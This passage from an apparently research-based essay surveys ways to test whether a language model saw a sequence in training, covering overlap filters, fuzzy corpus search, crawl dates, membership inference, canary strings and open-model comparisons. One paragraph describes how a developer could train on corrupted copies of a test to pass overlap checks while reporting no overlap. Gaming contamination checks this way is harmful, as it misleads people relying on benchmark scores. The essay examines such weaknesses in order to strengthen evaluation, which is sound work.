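A stricter filter removed any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a recorded passage. The new models then completed about 1 per cent of the passages. More of these were patterns that a model could continue without a copy in its training data, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found nothing more creative in models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

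For tests that use non-human sequences, the 40 per cent means that finding no exact match is poor evidence against memorisation, unless the string is random enough to make near-copies unlikely too. The 1 per cent includes cases where a model may have applied a rule, although other lists of Roman numerals could well have remained in the corpus.

Overlap counts are also easy to evade. The same researchers made many different corrupted copies of a recent text, replacing about half of the tokens in each with random ones. After further training on these copies, even a model with half a billion weights could recite the original. A developer who wanted a good score could train on a test in this form and truthfully report no overlap.

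A search for matching text can also miss a copy in which names have been changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables had been renamed, OLMoTrace was good at finding the source of very short code snippets but much worse than a rival method on snippets of more than 15 tokens. Each new name interrupts the run of matching text. Replacing the digits in a number puzzle with letters would have the same effect.

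Some newer tools allow for differences in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word by a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, and searches for sequences of similar words. Ninety-five per cent of searches over 1.4 trillion tokens take less than 0.28 seconds. In a check of 2,564 test questions, exact matching flagged 338, and SoftMatcha 2 flagged another 36, of which 29 proved genuine. One question was to find the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The corpus contained the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution.

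This method is useful for templates with changed numbers, but less useful for strings made only of symbols. A hash, for example, has no words to replace with similar ones. For a list of numbers, the method might return many other lists whose numbers appear in similar contexts, whether or not they follow the same rule. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that its speed also depends on regularities of natural language.

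### Public crawls as a stand-in for a private corpus

When a developer keeps its corpus private, a tester can still search public web crawls, since the developer probably used some of the same pages. A match makes exposure likely, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that the sequence was absent, because crawls differ a great deal. Xu and colleagues classed 2.7 per cent of the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, as contaminated ("dirty") in one crawl from early 2025, and 33 per cent in the next. They estimate that Common Crawl holds about a petabyte in total, more than 20 times the text they indexed. A developer may also have bought or generated data that no crawl contains.

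### Training cutoffs

A training cutoff is good evidence that a string was absent only if the string did not exist when training ended. Xu and colleagues found none of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition in two corpora that end in 2020 and 2022, but they found three in a crawl from January 2025.

A stated cutoff date shows that a later sequence was absent only if that date covers all of the training text. Wrong catalogue dates may have let later text into talkie's corpus, and web pages are hard to date as well. Dodge and colleagues dated each page by when the Internet Archive first recorded it, but the Archive had recorded only about 65 per cent of C4's pages, sometimes many months after they appeared. The date of the crawl is safer, because a copy of the web made in April 2019 can't contain text written later.

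Even a reliable crawl date covers only the crawled part of the training data. Developers can add newer material in later stages of training, and the published cutoff may refer only to pretraining. As with the historical models, asking a model about later events may not reveal this newer material.

If a string is older than the cutoff, its date gives almost no information about whether it was absent. HumanEval, which dates from 2021, had no dirty items in the January 2025 crawl, although it may well have been present in some other form.

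### Guessing from the model's probabilities

Researchers use membership inference to try to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method, in which researchers train several imitation models, some with a given record and some without, and learn how their outputs differ. In simpler versions, they measure the model's loss on the text and take an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it.

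These methods work poorly on large language models. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review, concludes that under rigorous conditions they do no better than random guessing on pretraining data. One reason is that developers now train on more text and repeat it less, so a single document has less effect on the weights. Another is that it can be unclear what counts as absent. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the corpus may overlap heavily with text inside it.

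Some earlier results looked better because the tests were flawed. If the texts known to be in the corpus are older than the comparison texts, a method can separate the two groups by age. *Winter Soldier* (2025) adds that these methods often require access to a model's weights or full probabilities, and that they offer no guarantee against false detection.

Membership inference has a further problem with non-human test sequences. A model will have a low loss on a sequence if it has memorised it or if it has correctly inferred the rule behind it, so membership inference would flag the sequence as training data in either case.

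Pooling many texts helps, because small signals add up. If a method is right about single texts 52 per cent of the time, 2,500 independent texts would put the result two standard errors above chance. A tester with a random generator can publish half of its strings, keep the other half secret, and later compare a new model's average loss on the two halves. Both halves come from the same generator, so neither is older or harder than the other. A lower loss on the published half would show that the model had trained on those strings. If the model had instead learned the generator's general rule from them, its loss would fall on both halves, and the comparison would not detect the training.

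### Marker strings

A tester can also put a long random string, called a marker or canary, in every file of a test, partly so that developers can find and remove the files. If they don't, the tester may be able to tell from the marker, since a model can't predict a random string that wasn't in its training data. *Winter Soldier* notes that researchers have deliberately made models memorise text to detect training data.

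Unlike ordinary membership inference, this method guarantees a limit on the chance of a false positive. Because the marker is random, a model that never trained on it or on anything derived from it has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of a loss at least 20 bits below the number of random bits in the marker. If the developer doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can ask the model to complete the marker, but this test is much less sensitive.

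A model's failure to recite the marker proves little, as the earlier attempts to extract training data showed. A filter may also have removed the marker and left the test, or someone may have copied the questions to another site without it. The marker can also appear without the test, such as when people quote it in a discussion. So a recited marker is strong evidence that the marker was in the training data, and somewhat weaker evidence that the test was.

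### Repeating the test on an open model

When a commercial model's training data can't be searched, the most informative substitute may be to give the same test to a model whose data anyone can search, such as OLMo. If OLMo succeeds on a string and a careful search finds no copy, near-copy or similar format, then a model of that kind can succeed without having seen them. This doesn't establish what the commercial model's training data contained, but it gives less reason to think that model succeeded because it had seen such text.

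If the open model fails, the result is harder to interpret. The model may be smaller or less well trained than the commercial one, or it may have lacked text that the commercial model had. Testing several sizes of the open model trained on the same corpus would help, since steady improvement with size would suggest that the failure came from limited capability rather than missing text.

An open corpus also lets one test directly for copying. Liu, Min and colleagues built a predictor that finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that occurs in the Pile, and predicts whatever followed it there. It correctly predicted about 47 per cent of the tokens in new documents of the same kinds, and more than 75 per cent where the matching stretch had at least 15 tokens. If this predictor does as well as the language model on a test string, copying from the corpus is enough to explain the score.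 If it does far worse, word-for-word copying is not enough, although the model could still have learned from renamed or reformatted examples.

### Searching for a rule

The methods differ in what they can certify as absent:

| Method | Exact string | Format | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the full corpus | Yes, in each notation searched | Partly, if the pattern misses little | Only in the notations scanned |
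| Training cutoff | Yes, if the string is newer and nothing leaked | Only if the format is newer | Only if the rule is newer |
| Membership inference | No | No | No |
| Marker strings | No, but they can show presence | No | No |
| Open model with a searchable corpus | Yes, for that model | Partly, for that model | Hardly, for that model |

The last column is the least certain, but a tester with an open corpus can search for any series that follows a given rule, as well as for one exact string. For the series above, a program could check every run of ten two-digit numbers to see whether the multipliers five and three produce the last eight from the first two, whatever those two are. The chance that a random run passes is about one in 8 × 10¹⁵, so a match would almost certainly come from the rule.

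A scan with no matches would show only that the rule's output is absent as a plain list of two-digit numbers. The output could still appear in hexadecimal, in a column of a wider table, or with letters in place of digits. The tester can scan for each notation they think of, but they can't list every possible notation. A program that prints the series is even harder to find, because people can write the same calculation in countless ways.

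The program can search for the whole family by working out the two multipliers from the first four numbers of a run and checking them on the other six. But every list that rises in equal steps and stays below 97 also belongs to the family. For example, the run 10 20 30 40 50 has multipliers of 2 and 96. The scan would therefore return an enormous number of ordinary lists, and the tester would have to decide which of them were similar enough to the test to count.
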